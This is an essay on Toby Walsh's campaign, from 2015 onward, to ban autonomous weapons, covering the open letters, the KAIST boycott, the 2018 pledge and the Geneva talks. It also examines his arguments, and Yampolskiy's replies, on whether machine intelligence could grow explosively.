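# Toby Walsh on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI, 2015 to 2023

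## Toby Walsh and his campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist and a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. His research is in automated reasoning, much of it on programs that search for solutions satisfying many constraints, such as a timetable in which no room is double-booked. He has also worked on social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He was scientific director of NICTA, Australia's national research centre for information technology, which later became Data61, and is now chief scientist of UNSW's AI institute. His books for general readers include *It's Alive!* (2017), also published as *Android Dreams*, *2062* (2018), *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022) and *Faking It* (2023). Since 2015 he has also campaigned for a ban on weapons that choose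 their own targets, mainly by collecting other researchers' signatures. By October 2015, UNSW was calling him an "accidental activist".

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The first of these letters defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". The full text, archived by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, gives the example of an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that searches for and kills people who meet pre-set criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for them.

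Walsh deliberately left the definition loose. He told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that this would leave room for bargaining at the end of negotiations, and he conceded that "fire and forget" weapons already sound a lot like autonomy. The ban that the signatories wanted was narrower than their definition. It covered "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which excluded missile defence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the letter's primary authors, told the same magazine that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, since they kill no one.

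"Meaningful human control" is harder to define. Roughly, it means that people must control the choice of targets and each use of force, but states have never agreed on how much control is meaningful. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, told diplomats in April 2018 that requiring such control and banning autonomous weapons were "two sides of the same coin", provided the control was truly meaningful. Much of the diplomatic disagreement is about what would meet that condition. The United States, for instance, has since 2012 required "appropriate" levels of human judgment, which may well be a weaker requirement.

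The diplomats meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from the early 1980s on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols to the treaty, each covering one kind of weapon. Walsh's model was a 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers, and he said that because of this ban no arms company sells them. States agreed in November 2013 to look into autonomous weapons, and about 90 of them attended nine days of informal meetings in May 2014 and April 2015, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Briefing* (2015). After a third informal round in April 2016, they created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to every state in the treaty, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017).

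All these bodies decide by consensus, so one state's objection is enough to defeat a proposal. The rule applies to decisions to continue talks, to turn them into negotiations, and to adopt the text of a protocol. A government that dislikes a ban can therefore block it without winning the argument or gathering allies. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) quotes Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, who complained after the November 2017 meeting that the "vast majority" of states were ready to act but could not because a minority opposed it. Walsh's letters could put pressure on governments, but they could not change the consensus rule.

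### The letters of 2015 and 2017

Russell and Walsh announced the first letter in late July 2015 at a press conference in Buenos Aires, during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings. Walsh had helped to draft it and afterwards handled much of the press. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, hosted it online. The letter is not addressed to anyone, but Walsh said its purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". Its signatories warned of an arms race and of cheap weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators, and ended by asking for a ban.

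The number of signatures depends heavily on the date of the count. UNSW later said that more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed by the letter's release, and Communications of the ACM reported over 1,500 on 27 July. Two days later Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other people. By 15 January 2016 there were 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The often-quoted figure of 20,000 is therefore right, but only about one signatory in seven worked in AI or robotics. These researchers included 14 current or past presidents of professional associations in the field, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with 21 of his staff. Most newspapers led with the physicist Stephen Hawking and with Elon Musk.

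Seventeen months later, in December 2016, the CCW's states agreed to begin formal talks. Walsh has said that the letter "helped push this issue up the agenda" and helped to start those talks. It is plausible that the letter made the issue a higher priority, but its role in starting the talks is hard to establish, since governments had been meeting on the subject for over a year before anyone signed it.

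In 2017 Walsh sought support from companies for a new letter. He collected the signatures himself, and a note on the letter gave his university address for firms that wished to join. When he released it at that year's IJCAI, in Melbourne, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries had signed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* records 126 from 28 countries by 25 August, and by November there were 137. Musk signed again, as did Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and so did the deep-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both founded companies. Most of the other signatories came from much smaller firms, many of them makers of robots. Before this only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy was the first to sign.

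UNSW's press release, which survives as the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), says the founders urged the UN to "ban their use internationally". The word "ban" does not appear in the letter itself, published in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). In the letter, the founders welcomed the new Group of Governmental Experts and offered it technical advice. They asked states to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid destabilising effects, and ended by imploring them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". States could do that through a ban or by other means.

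Morris (2017), reporting for Fortune on the day of release, noticed that the letter was "more circumspect" than the press release. Most people missed the difference, and the letter is still described as a call for a ban, as in Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*. Walsh, Russell and Gariepy each called for a ban in their own statements that day, but it would be wrong to count all 116 founders as having done so. A softer text is easier for the head of a company to sign, which may be why Walsh's second letter asked for less than his first.

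The letter was meant to coincide with the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts on 21 August, but that meeting did not take place because several states had not paid their dues. The Group first met from 13 to 17 November and adopted a report. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, states agreed in the report that the existing laws of war apply fully to lethal autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

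A week before that meeting, Walsh had also appealed to his own government by organising a letter from 122 Australian researchers in AI and robotics to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. According to UNSW, the signatories explicitly asked Australia to become the 20th country to call for a ban, to announce it at the Geneva meeting, and to work with other states towards a new international agreement. On the same day, Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, released a matching letter to the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, signed by hundreds of people, including Hinton and Bengio. Neither government did as the researchers asked, and neither country is on the Future of Life Institute's later list of 30 states in favour of a ban.

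### Appearances at the United Nations

In October 2015 UNSW announced that Walsh would "address the United Nations", and his later biographies mention that he has spoken there. Both statements are loosely true, but the events at which he is known to have spoken were side events and press briefings. A side event is a meeting that an outside group holds in a UN building, usually over lunch, for any diplomats who want to attend. An expert who testifies in a formal session speaks to the assembled delegations, and the remarks form part of the official proceedings. Russell testified in a formal session in April 2015, but there is no sign that Walsh ever has.

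His first appearance was in New York on 20 October 2015, at the invitation of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, was holding its annual session. He spoke at a morning press briefing in a church-owned building across the street from the UN. The side event followed at one o'clock in a conference room inside the UN, according to Robohub's *Fully autonomous weapons* (2015). The committee had no decision to make on autonomous weapons that year.

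On 14 April 2016, during the third informal CCW meeting, Walsh was in Geneva for a campaign side event on using meaningful human control to define autonomous weapons. The event's programme is in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016). The official list of experts for that week's formal sessions, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, does not include him. It does include Jai Galliott, another academic from his university, who spoke on the military value and risks of such weapons.

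Walsh returned to Geneva on 15 December 2016, the day before states were due to decide on formal talks. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward* (2016), he shared a panel with Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. In November 2017 he came back to Geneva as a member of the campaign's delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts and gave the opening remarks at a side event on the first day. AFP (2017), in *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks*, quoted him as saying there, "I am actually quite confident that we will ban these weapons." He worried, though, that nations might wait for people to die first.

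There is no evidence that Walsh appeared at the UN again between 2018 and 2023. *Toby Walsh, AI expert, is racing to stop the killer robots*, a 2019 interview reprinted in The Sunday Guardian, confirms that he kept working with the campaign. In 2022, after he had criticised the Russian military's use of AI, Russia barred him and 120 other Australians from entering the country.

### The KAIST boycott

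In February 2018 the Korea Times reported that KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities, had opened a research centre on AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The newspaper said the centre's purpose was to join the "global competition to develop autonomous arms". Korean media also mentioned unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, the example used in the 2015 letter. Hanwha's involvement added to the worry because the company made cluster munitions and, according to researchers, had built an autonomous sentry gun.

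Walsh wrote to KAIST in early March to ask what the centre was doing, but got no answer for a month. He then organised a boycott. A final total of 56 researchers from 30 countries, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, declared that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Their letter was due to be published on 4 April, a few days before the next CCW meeting.

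KAIST replied as soon as a journalist from Times Higher Education rang about the letter. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention of building such weapons and promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Walsh was not satisfied at first. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* reported him saying that the statement left "some questions unanswered" and that he had been told of four autonomous weapons projects at the centre. After he consulted his co-signatories, they called off the boycott on 9 April. He told New Atlas (2018) that he was "very pleased".

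The KAIST boycott had the quickest result of anything Walsh organised. He had picked one institution, asked its president for a one-sentence assurance, and put at stake something a research university cares about. Within days, Human Rights Watch cited the episode to diplomats in Geneva. But KAIST did not promise to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha, and the boycotters had not asked for any way to check that it kept its word. KAIST also said it had never planned such weapons, so it is unclear whether the boycott stopped a project or only produced a denial. The promise also depends on what counts as "meaningful human control". Walsh took it to mean that KAIST would ensure such control over "any AI-based weapon that will be developed", which would still allow a wide range of AI-based weapons.

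### The 2018 pledge and whether signatories kept it

The 2015 and 2017 letters did not commit their signatories to anything. Russell acknowledged in 2015 that a person could in theory consistently work on AI weapons while arguing for a treaty against them. The pledge that the Future of Life Institute released at IJCAI in Stockholm on 18 July 2018 was meant to go further. Its signatories called on governments to pass strong laws against lethal autonomous weapons and, until such laws exist, promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced the pledge, and Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, names Walsh as another key organiser. When it was released, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. By April 2026, the signature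 count on the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) was 5,218.

Nobody monitors the pledge, and breaking it carries no penalty. For nearly all of those signatories, there is no evidence of whether they have kept it. There is evidence for a few famous ones, and it is not encouraging.

Google itself never signed, but its subsidiary Google DeepMind did, as did Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who is now Google's chief scientist. In June 2018, after staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google had published its own principles. These ruled out AI for weapons and for any other technology built mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. Google removed that promise on 4 February 2025. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, which Hassabis co-wrote,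 does not mention weapons. It cites a global competition for AI leadership and the belief that democracies should lead, and it replaces the list of forbidden uses with a weighing of benefits against risks. Google said that in this weighing it would consider whether a job needs purpose-built research or only general-purpose technology.

Two decisions by Google in 2026 seem to follow that last distinction. In February it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. In April it agreed to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" (Tom's Hardware, *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal (Fortune, 2026). The contract includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons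 without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over the deal, argues that the "should not" clause binds nobody and that a signatory like Dean could not consistently stay. Hassabis has defended the company's course by arguing that the world has become more dangerous, and has said that "nothing's changed about our principles". The latter claim is hard to accept, because the 2025 revision removed a specific prohibition. It is less clear whether DeepMind has broken the 2018 pledge. No public evidence shows Gemini choosing a target by itself, and supplying a general model is not the same as building a weapon. But the signatories also promised not to *support* the use of such weapons, and Google has agreed to terms under which it may never learn whether it is doing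 so.

Musk signed in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (February 2026) reported that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, were competing to build voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms for the Pentagon, apparently in the same contest that Google had just left. Such a swarm might pass as being under human control if a person names each target by voice, but if the drones pick the targets, it is a large group of weapons like the armed quadcopter in the 2015 letter. The contest is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two the Pentagon has asked for.

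## The arguments for and against a ban

Walsh has given several reasons for banning weapons that choose their own targets, and they do not all support the same ban. In 2017 his main argument was that the machines were incompetent. "I'm most worried not about smart AI but stupid AI," he wrote in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He asked readers to imagine a Predator drone over Iraq, rather than the Terminator, with a computer replacing the pilot and deciding when to fire a missile. He said current technology could not make such decisions correctly.

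The signatories of the letter he organised that month to the Australian prime minister held that lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control are on the wrong side of a clear moral line. This moral objection would apply even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. An expert from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), explained such a view by saying that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

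The 2015 letter, which Walsh reprinted in The Conversation, is mostly about consequences. Its signatories thought a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with developing autonomous weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no costly or rare materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines protects the owner's troops, but said it also makes going to war easier. Walsh added in 2016 that the machines would mostly fight people, many of them civilians, because modern wars are so unequal.

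In the longer term, he expected autonomous weapons to become weapons of mass destruction. "One programmer will be able to control a whole army," he wrote in 2017. Killing thousands with small arms has always required many people willing to do it, and an autonomous army would remove that requirement.

Walsh's worry moves from machines that are too stupid to machines that are too capable, and the two problems call for different rules. If a drone might mistake a farmer for a soldier, the natural remedy is a moratorium until some machine passes a test. But better accuracy makes things worse if the worry is that drones will cheaply kill whomever their owner names, because only a fairly competent weapon can pick out the members of one ethnic group. A rule against that danger would have to limit sales, numbers and weapons aimed at people. Requiring human control might not be enough, since one officer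 could approve ten thousand targets at a time.

Walsh used both worries to support one ban, on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. This is consistent, but if supporters mainly emphasize the machines' incompetence, their case for the ban will weaken if the machines improve. Russell came to a similar view. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that the early focus on accidental targeting "was a strategic mistake", although it was one of the main concerns that had brought the subject to Geneva.

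### Could robots fight more lawfully than soldiers?

The most serious argument against a ban is that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made it in a 2009 book, and Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* restates it. Arkin relied on a US Army medical survey from the Iraq war, in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what counted as one. A robot therefore only has to behave better than the average soldier to save lives. It does not get tired or feel anger over a dead friend, and because it does not fear for its own survival, it can hold its fire when a situation is unclear, where a soldier might reasonably shoot in self-defence. In Arkin's design, a software module contains the laws of war and the mission's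 rules of engagement, and it blocks the weapon from firing unless the situation satisfies all of them.

The academy's article applies this design to the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It argues that a drone built to Arkin's plan would have stored the hospital's coordinates as a no-fire area and would not have fired. According to the US military's investigation, the hospital was on a no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off in a hurry without the list. This weakens the example, because a drone launched in the same hurry could also have lacked the list.

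Arkin is more cautious than some of the people who cite him. In his counterpoint to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but said he did not favour lethal weapons of any kind. In Communications of the ACM he supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons could obey the law better than people do. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* goes further, arguing that it would be "morally wrong" to ban the research before anyone knows how much automation might reduce the harm of war. The United States has also argued in Geneva that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. In December 2021 its representative, Josh Dorosin, again rejected a ban and suggested a non-binding code of conduct.

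Within days of Walsh releasing the 2015 letter, Ackerman (2015) argued in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, so people should work on making them ethical. Ackerman wrote that the real question was whether armed robots could "perform better than armed humans in combat", a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots*. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine that this reasoning is inconsistent because it assumes both that the trained soldiers of civilised countries break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists will respect those laws when they program their own robots.

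I find that a good reply to Ackerman, but it only partly answers Arkin.

Arkin's safeguard protects civilians only if the weapon's owner wants it to, and the Dakota article concedes that another military could make firing the default. But a law-abiding army could accept this and still ask why it should give up a more accurate weapon. Walsh would have to answer that adopting the weapon would speed up the arms race and spread such weapons to everyone else. This is a claim about politics, so improving the software could not disprove it.

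### Existing law and control by design

Opponents of a ban also argue that the law already deals with the problem. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The Dakota article proposes adding detailed standards and realistic tests for each kind of weapon. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can find its own target after launch, would only have to distinguish tanks from passenger vehicles within a set area. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would have to do much more, such as recognising that a wounded soldier can no longer fight.

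This is a reasonable answer to the worry about stupid AI, but it would not slow an arms race or keep cheap weapons off the black market. The reviews are also weak. Few states have certified that they carry them out regularly, and a state can avoid one by calling a weapon a minor modification of an old one. A state could easily say this of an update that lets an existing drone choose its own targets.

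Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, objected to the definition. He had supported the campaign in its early days but changed his mind. He argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. He pointed out that the Australian navy already had guns that could detect, assess and destroy incoming missiles by themselves. He thought many signatories really feared sentient robots, which he said would never exist. He also thought UN bans were "virtually useless" because bad actors ignore them.

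Walsh replied point by point in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation. He wrote that the letter had nothing to do with sentience and that bans had worked, since states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines. He considered the naval guns irrelevant because they are defensive. He answered the claim about human intervention by citing the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas. He said that in automatic mode it would kill anyone it detected up to four kilometres away who did not clearly surrender.

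The sentry gun is a poor counterexample because Galliott had already granted that people need not oversee a weapon while it is in use. He claimed that they control it earlier, when they design and deploy it. A gun that guards a border may also count as defensive, in which case Walsh's ban would not cover it.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who supports a ban, gives a better reply. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he imagines a four-legged robot carrying explosives to a military outpost. While it walks, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot blows up the wounded, even though the designers and the commander may all have acted properly. Control by design covers only what people foresaw, so Wallach wants someone to authorise each attack as it happens. He admits that the same objection applies to cruise missiles, which operators often cannot redirect after launch and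 which the 2015 letter exempts.

### Verification and the blinding-laser precedent

Australia's official position in 2016 was that it was a good time to consider the risks of autonomous weapons, but that states "should not underestimate the complexity" of defining limits, implementing them and verifying that others complied. Walsh (2016) quotes this statement in *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'* and calls it "not just unhelpful but also wrong".

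Walsh replied that almost no banned weapon has a compliance regime. No international body inspects for blinding lasers or anti-personnel mines. The 1975 convention on biological weapons relies on states to report on themselves and on UN Security Council investigations, which had never taken place. Chemical weapons are the main exception, since that treaty has its own inspectors. Walsh also thought an exact definition was unnecessary. The laser protocol sets no limit on wavelength or power, and states could likewise require "meaningful" human control and let a consensus on its meaning emerge. He was sure that a consensus would emerge, but ten years later it has not.

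Walsh was right that states can conclude a ban without inspectors, but it is less clear that a ban on autonomous weapons would work like the earlier ones. Wallach points out that blinding lasers and mines were fairly easy to define, and that anyone can prove their use afterwards, which lets the Red Cross and other outsiders shame the offender. A military can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and the difference between a permitted robot and a forbidden one may be "a few lines of code or a switch", which a state could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. Injuries are also weaker evidence than they are for blinding lasers, because a drone leaves the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

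Walsh had made much the same observation in 2015, when he wrote that "only a few lines of code" would turn an autonomous car into an offensive weapon. He meant that a ban could not stop the technology and would have to work through stigma. Stigma could still have some effect. Armies train with their weapons and companies advertise them, so a large force that relied on forbidden software might struggle to hide it for long. But a government that expects its rivals to cheat, and doubts that it would find out, has a strong reason to keep its own options open. The arms race that Walsh fears makes this problem worse.

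Walsh also conceded that a ban would not stop terrorists, but said they would have to develop the weapons themselves because nobody would sell them any. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Galliott that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was practically on the shelves of hardware stores. *Beyond Deadlock* (Zając, 2022) argues that a lone attacker could already strap a time bomb to a delivery drone, and that governments should therefore treat privately armed robots as a serious crime, as they do explosives. A treaty between states would probably do more to keep terrorists from getting sophisticated weapons than to keep them from getting crude ones.

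### What the two sides could agree on

In 2019 Walsh and Arkin published a joint proposal, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, in IEEE Spectrum with Russell, the former Pentagon adviser Paul Scharre and others. Its main recommendation was a temporary, renewable moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. The group also accepted Arkin's central point that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to civilians.

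Both men can support a moratorium without agreeing on when it should end. Arkin could support lifting it once machines outperform soldiers, while Walsh could keep supporting its renewal because he thinks machines should never make the decision to kill. Both also accept defences against incoming missiles. Zając calls the proposal a "minimal compromise" and would add a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons and moratoria on very small weapons and on machines that learn during combat. He prefers moratoria because nobody knows whether machines will ever be able to follow the law reliably. He also accuses campaigners of making such measures conditional on a total ban.

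By 2026 some of the most prominent supporters of a treaty were asking for something narrower than a total ban. In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding instrument that would prohibit two types of autonomous weapon and restrict others. The prohibited types would be weapons that target people, however accurate they are, and weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, a category that covers much of Walsh's worry about stupid AI.

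### Ukraine and the Russian entry ban

Walsh's best-known comments on the war in Ukraine apply his argument about incompetent machines to a landmine already in use, Russia's POM-3. The mine uses a seismic sensor to detect footsteps, then throws a warhead about a metre into the air, where it explodes. Russia claimed that the mine had AI that could recognise Russian soldiers. In The Conversation's *Bet you're on the list*, Walsh called this "an absurd claim", because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers' footsteps produce the same vibrations. He worried that states would increasingly use the label "AI" to make indiscriminate weapons sound selective.

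He had raised the same concerns in The Australian in April 2022, and Russia barred him from the country on 16 June 2022. Free Malaysia Today's *Russia blacklists 121 'Russophobic' Australians, including journalists* (2022), published that day, names him. Accounts that say he was barred in 2023 may be confusing the 2022 list with a later one. The Russian foreign ministry added 48 more people on 21 June 2023, according to Interfax's *Russia bans another 48 Australians from entering its territory*. Walsh noticed that the 2022 list has 121 entries but only 120 people, because one air force officer appears twice.

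Walsh is confident that the newspaper article caused his ban, since its author was the only technology journalist on the list. This is a plausible guess. According to TASS, the ministry presented the whole list as a response to Australian sanctions and described the experts and journalists on it as people who "shape a Russophobic agenda".

The war has given armies a practical reason to want more autonomy. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have built drones that can keep following a target after the pilot has picked it. A person still selects the target, so these drones fall outside the 2015 definition, but software that tracks a chosen vehicle is not far from software that chooses one. Some weapons sent to the war are more autonomous. The Dakota article mentions press reports that Britain was supplying Brimstone missiles and that Russia had deployed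 four Marker ground robots, built to find and destroy tanks by themselves. These reports describe what the weapons can do but do not establish how often anyone has let them choose a target. Outsiders would have trouble finding that out, as Wallach predicted.

### The UN talks in late 2026

In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts held its final session before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference and adopted a report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the report as heavily watered down and says both countries weakened the text. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda.

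By the middle of the week, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year, but the rules required consensus. Løvold reports that over the last two days the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

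States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will keep drafting until 2028, and 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the decision on whether to make the text binding awaits their recommendation. Russia and the United States will each still be able to veto a binding text then. Walsh said in Geneva in November 2017 that he was "quite confident" of a ban, but by 2026 states had not agreed even to negotiate one there.

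Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue it outside the convention. A group of states did this in the 1990s, when the convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines and they negotiated the Ottawa Treaty separately. By Wallach's count, 162 countries had joined it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) questions whether this would work for autonomous weapons. Many countries used mines, so a treaty had value even without the great powers, whereas only the most advanced militaries were likely to have autonomous weapons for some time. Cheap drones have weakened that argument, because many more countries could now build such weapons and would have something to give up. But a treaty would still not bind states that stayed out, such as Russia, which never joined the Ottawa Treaty and so is not bound by its ban on mines like the POM-3.

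## Why Walsh doubts that machine intelligence will run away

Walsh fears weapons that keep getting better, but he has long doubted that AI will start improving itself at explosive speed. He still expects machines to surpass people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted that superhuman AI was "just 30 or 40 years away", which would mean between 2046 and 2056. He disputed only that "run away exponential growth" would follow, and gave six arguments against it.

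The idea Walsh was attacking goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers preferred "singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil dated it to about 2045. Walsh defines the technological singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and its intelligence then starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude.

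Walsh has two mathematical quibbles with the idea of a singularity. The first is that the function 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity, since it is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1. Exponential growth, such as 2^t, is finite at every moment, so most believers in a singularity are not predicting one in the mathematical sense. The second is that the shape of the growth depends on how intelligence is measured. If a machine's score doubles every year, the score grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly. Walsh set this problem aside by assuming that some reasonable scale of intelligence exists, which is a large assumption that much of the evidence from 2026 depends on.

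### The six arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had published arguments very similar to Walsh's in 2015, although he leaned towards expecting a singularity, and he thanked Walsh for encouraging the reply.

Walsh first argues that faster chips alone will not make machines intelligent, just as a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn a decent game. This is speculation, and Walsh is probably right about dogs. But he also forecasts machines far more intelligent than a dog, and although speed cannot create such a machine, it would matter a great deal once one existed. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), who found Walsh's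 arguments "far from conclusive" in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, a machine no cleverer than a good researcher would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, though it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

The "anthropocentric" argument is that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason for runaway growth to begin when machines reach it. Believers in runaway growth answer that people are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh calls this circular, because it assumes that people are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process. Yampolskiy defended the human level as a threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an idealised computer can calculate exactly what a person could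 by following rules with unlimited time and paper. This does little to support his case, because a cheap programmable calculator with unlimited memory could calculate the same things, and nobody expects it to design AI.

A better reply is that the threshold is skill at AI research, and the researchers a machine has to surpass happen to be human. Walsh's charge of circularity is also weaker because he himself predicts that people will build superhuman machines. He can still say that those machines might not set off a singularity, but he needs another argument to show this.

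One of Walsh's arguments, which he called "meta-intelligence" and considered among his strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. He wrote that a system might learn to understand text or prove mathematical identities without being able to improve the learning algorithm it runs on. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. People had done that, with difficulty. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people in every field is by definition superior at AI research too. He still called Walsh's objection "probably the strongest", because nobody knew how far such improvement could go. His reply refutes the claim that a fully superhuman machine could not do the research, but it doesn't establish how much each improvement would gain.

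Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is easiest to follow in numbers. Suppose a machine starts at level 1, its first upgrade adds 1/2, the next 1/4 and the next 1/8. It can upgrade itself forever and never pass 2. Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains do not always have a finite total. If the upgrades add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on (the harmonic series), the level eventually passes any number you choose. But the growth is very slow. After n steps the level is roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, so after a million steps it is only about 14, and doubling that takes nearly two trillion steps. Yampolskiy's series therefore has no upper limit, contrary to Walsh's argument, but it does not produce an explosion unless the steps themselves become much quicker.

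Whether they do depends on how fast the machine's research ability grows compared with the difficulty of the research. Walsh cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who called the rising difficulty a "complexity brake". Suppose that a machine twice as capable does research twice as fast. If each doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the last, the doublings arrive at a steady rate and growth is exponential, as in Walsh's definition. If the work grows by less than that, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it grows by more, each doubling takes longer. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy had an estimate of how fast the work grows, so neither could settle the argument.

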